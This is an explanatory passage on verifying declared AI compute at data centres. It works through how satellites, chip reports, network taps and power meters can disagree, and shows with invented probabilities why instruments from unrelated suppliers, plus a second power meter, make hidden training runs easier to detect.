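Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, mainly from their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. To find those, inspectors would need other evidence, such as sales records, building permits and whistleblowers. A compromised supplier could falsify a meter's readings, but not what an engineer tells an inspector in person. The reliability of this evidence depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are.

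Compromised instruments are easier to deal with at declared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the instruments leave too much doubt, the parties can switch the chips off, because confirming that a machine is off is much easier than establishing what it is computing.

### When three instruments disagree

Baker and colleagues describe their methods as largely independent layers that reinforce each other. At a particular site, their independence depends on who made the devices.

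Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, and its owner declares that 4,000 are busy and the rest are idle. A busy chip accounts for 1 kilowatt, including cooling, and an idle one for 0.3. The site should therefore use

4,000 × 1 + 6,000 × 0.3 = 5,800 kilowatts

The chip reports show 4,000 busy chips, and the network taps record the amount of traffic that many would produce. But the power meter reads 9,300 kilowatts, which would mean that 9,000 chips are busy. Either the meter is wrong, or the chip reports and the taps are both wrong and the owner is hiding a training run on 5,000 chips.

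Assume that the three instruments come from three unrelated suppliers, and that each supplier has a 1% chance of producing false readings. The probability that only the meter is wrong is

0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0098

and the probability that only the other two are wrong is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.000099

The first explanation is 99 times more likely. The inspector should check the meter before accusing anyone.

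Suppose that one company made both the chips and the taps. A single compromise of that company would falsify both readings, so the probability that only the meter is right becomes 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099, the same as the probability that only the meter is wrong. The three readings, which previously favoured the owner by 99 to 1, no longer favour either explanation. Software that took a majority vote would still accept the chip and tap readings and discard the meter's, which might be the only accurate one.

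| Suppliers | Only the power reading is wrong | Chip reports and taps are wrong | Which is more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated suppliers | 0.98% | 0.0099% | A false power reading, by 99 to 1 |
| One supplier for chips and taps | 0.99% | 0.99% | Neither |
| The same, with a second unrelated meter that agrees with the first | 0.0099% | 0.98% | A hidden training run, by 99 to 1 |

An owner who wants to hide a training run has no reason to make a meter read too high, so a falsely high reading is more likely to be an accident or someone else's attempt to frame the owner. If the chance of a falsely high reading is only 0.2%, the odds in the case with a shared supplier favour a hidden run by about 5 to 1. With unrelated suppliers, a false meter reading is still more likely than a hidden run, by about 20 to 1.

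These percentages are invented, and they leave out the important risk that an owner willing to tamper with one instrument may well tamper with another, since all three are in the owner's building. Buying from unrelated companies doesn't protect against that, so inspectors also need seals and surprise visits. Still, judging by the last row of the table, a modest amount of money would help most if spent on a second power meter from an unrelated maker, ideally placed outside the owner's fence. That meter could do more to settle the dispute than another thousand reports from the chips.
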